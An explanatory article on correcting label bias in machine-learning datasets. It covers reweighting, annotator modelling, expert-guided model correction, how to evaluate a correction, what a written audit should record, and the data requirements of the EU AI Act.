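On ordinary fairness datasets, the method reduced unfairness but increased measured error. For predicting which communities have high crime rates, it cut the violation of demographic parity from 0.42 to 0.01, while the error rate rose from 11.6% to 30.1%. Because the researchers measured error against the recorded labels, some of the increase could be the model correctly departing from biased labels, but the experiment can't show how much.

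The relabelled sample tests the assumption behind the weights, which is that the true rate of abuse is the same in both dialects. In the example, the panel judged 30% of posts abusive in both dialects, which supports aiming for equal rates. Blum and Stangl prove that reweighting the data to equalise the groups' shares of positive labels can recover the best model, but they also assume that the true shares are equal.

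If the true shares differ, reweighting can harm the group with more positive cases. Ionescu, Hernandez and colleagues (2026), in *Reweighting is not Harmless*, simulated this with an older formula:

weight = (share of the group × share of the label) / share with both

In the earlier example, 400 of 1,000 posts in A and 200 of 1,000 in B were labelled "abusive". Giving these labels a weight of 0.75 in A and 1.5 in B makes the weighted share 30% in both groups. That could be wrong in both worlds of the two-worlds example, since the true shares were 20% in both groups in one world, and 40% in A and 20% in B in the other.

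In the simulations, all labels were correct. In one setting, a minority group made up 20% of the data, and 13.5% of its members had the condition, compared with 10% of the majority. Reweighting narrowed the gap between the two groups' miss rates, but about three-quarters of the reduction came from missing more cases in the minority. The minority's miss rate rose by 6 percentage points, which meant about 82 more missed cases per 10,000 members. Overall accuracy hardly changed, so checking it alone would not have revealed this increase.

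Ionescu and colleagues use postpartum depression to show that the same weights can help or harm. If a minority group really has more cases and doctors record them accurately, reweighting hides some of those cases. If doctors screen the group less and record too few cases, reweighting may partly correct the labels.

Weighting a whole group's labels is also too imprecise when the errors are concentrated in certain posts. If annotators misread only the greeting, lowering the weight of every "abusive" label in dialect A reduces the influence of the correct labels too.

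### Modelling annotators separately

If the file records who assigned each label, a model can estimate each annotator's habits along with the content of the posts:

ln(p / (1 − p)) = severity of the post + annotator's strictness towards the dialect

Here p is the probability that this annotator labels this post abusive. The developer can then predict how a chosen annotator, or an average of several, would label a new post. This keeps real differences of opinion in the data. The method needs either random assignment of posts to annotators or enough posts that several annotators labelled, and it cannot remove a prejudice that all the annotators share.

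Parikh and colleagues apply a similar idea to groups of images. Their network learns a separate adjustment for each group's style of annotation and ignores the edges of the outlines in the suspect group. When it makes predictions, it applies the adjustment for a "reference" group to every image. The reference must be the group with the better labels, or the correction would spread the bias to every group. An automatic version picks the group that the network fits more closely in the first five rounds of training, but the researchers warn that those images may simply be easier.

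### Guiding a model with a small expert-annotated set

*Towards Effective Tools for Debugging Machine Learning Models* (Adebayo, 2022) proposes using a trusted set of 25 to 150 examples to correct both the labels and the model's reliance on cues. An expert lists the concepts that matter for the task, then gives each example a label, a value for each concept, a confidence score from 0 to 1, and a mark showing whether each concept should count for the answer, against it or not at all.

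The method, called model guiding, first converts the network so that its answer is a weighted sum of the expert's concepts. It then searches for changes to the training labels that keep the following total small:

size of the label changes + error on the changed training labels + error on the expert's labels + disagreement with the expert about which concepts matter

Each proposed set of changes also changes the model, which must fit the new labels. The expert receives a list of the training examples whose labels or use of concepts changed most, inspects them, and decides whether to accept the proposed corrections.

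Adebayo tested model guiding on wrong labels by switching 20% of the training labels in three image datasets. It found the switched labels with an AUC between 0.77 and 0.90, better than influence functions on all three datasets but slightly worse than DUTI, the earlier method it builds on. Its advantage was in removing reliance on misleading cues. The table shows each model's accuracy on the group of images it handled worst.

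| Dataset | Ordinary training | Better of two other corrections | Model guiding |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dog breeds | 61.1% | 65.3% | 85.5% |
| Land and water birds | 72.6% | 89.2% | 93.1% |
| Hand X-rays | 21.6% | 48.9% | 73.0% |

These are large gains for so few annotations, but they depend heavily on the expert. Adebayo warns that poor annotations will make the model worse, and that a trusted set copied from the training data will not change it. The method can also correct only what the expert lists, so an expert who does not know the dialect would probably leave out the greeting. A prejudiced expert could do more damage than a prejudiced annotator, because the method extends the expert's few dozen judgements to the whole dataset.

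### Checking the corrected model

To measure the effect of a correction, the developer retrains the model on the original and the corrected data, using several random seeds for each, and compares false alarms and missed cases in each group. The comparison needs trusted labels that were not used for the correction. If relabellers checked 400 posts, for example, the developer could use half to plan the correction and keep the other half for this comparison.

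The pattern of errors shows what went wrong. If the false-alarm rate for dialect A falls from 30% to 10% but its miss rate rises from 15% to 35%, the correction has probably made the filter too lenient towards A. If both kinds of error rise, the developer may have removed a cue that the model needed, such as dialect in the earlier example about swearing.

Brown and colleagues point out that melanoma is more common in people with lighter skin and breast cancer is more common in women, so ignoring skin tone or sex may make diagnosis worse. In their original effusion data, reducing the information about age made models slightly fairer but less accurate. Whether to accept that trade-off is a medical decision, and the developer should see the figures for both fairness and accuracy before making it.

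Small groups need the most accurate test labels. Adebayo flipped different shares of the test labels at random and measured how well predicted probabilities matched the labels in each group. On every dataset, flipping the same share of labels distorted this measure more for the smallest group than for the largest. A few mistakes in the trusted set could therefore make a good correction look harmful or a harmful one look good.

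### What a written audit should record

Someone who did not take part should be able to repeat the audit from its record and dispute the conclusion.

| Part of the audit | What to record |
|---|---|
| Question | The group, label and comparison, written down before the search |
| Data | The version, sources, labelling instructions and annotator records, including anything missing |
| Search | The models, explanation methods, settings and random seeds, and every cue tested, including those the auditor dismissed |
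| Planted-bias test | The kind and strength of each planted bias, with the numbers found, missed and falsely reported |
| Test of the model | The edits and control edits, with examples and average effects |
| Test of the labels | How the auditor drew the sample, who relabelled it, what they saw, and the results by group and direction, with intervals and splits |
| Correction | The options considered, the labels or weights changed, and who approved the change |
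| Retest | Error rates by group before and after, on trusted labels kept out of the correction |

Auditors should report the cues they tested and dismissed, because false alarms increase with the number of cues tested, and a reader who sees only the positive findings will take them all seriously. They should also keep the original labels with the corrected ones, in case the correction turns out to be wrong.

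### What EU law requires

The EU's AI Act sets rules for the data behind "high-risk" systems, such as those used in hiring, education or medical devices. The amended text in artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 10* covers training, validation and test data, and requires developers to manage how it is annotated and labelled. Developers must examine the data for biases that are likely to harm health, safety or fundamental rights, or to cause illegal discrimination, and take appropriate measures to detect, prevent and mitigate them. The data must also be sufficiently representative and, "to the best extent possible", free of errors. The article does not require explanation methods or blind relabelling.

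As of December 2026, these duties do not yet apply. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed them to 2 December 2027 for uses that the Act lists as high-risk, such as hiring, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products such as medical devices. The original dates were 2 August 2026 and 2 August 2027, according to the law firm Cooley. Systems on the market before the new dates come under the rules only if their design later changes significantly, but those intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 in any case.

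The same regulation added an article that already applies and lets developers process sensitive data, such as ethnic origin or health, in exceptional cases to detect and correct bias. They may do so only if it is strictly necessary and other data, including synthetic or anonymised data, would not suffice. They must restrict access, keep the data from other parties, record why they needed it, and delete it once they have corrected the bias or the retention period ends. An auditor who relies on such data should therefore decide early who will run the group comparisons, and save the resulting counts before the data is deleted.
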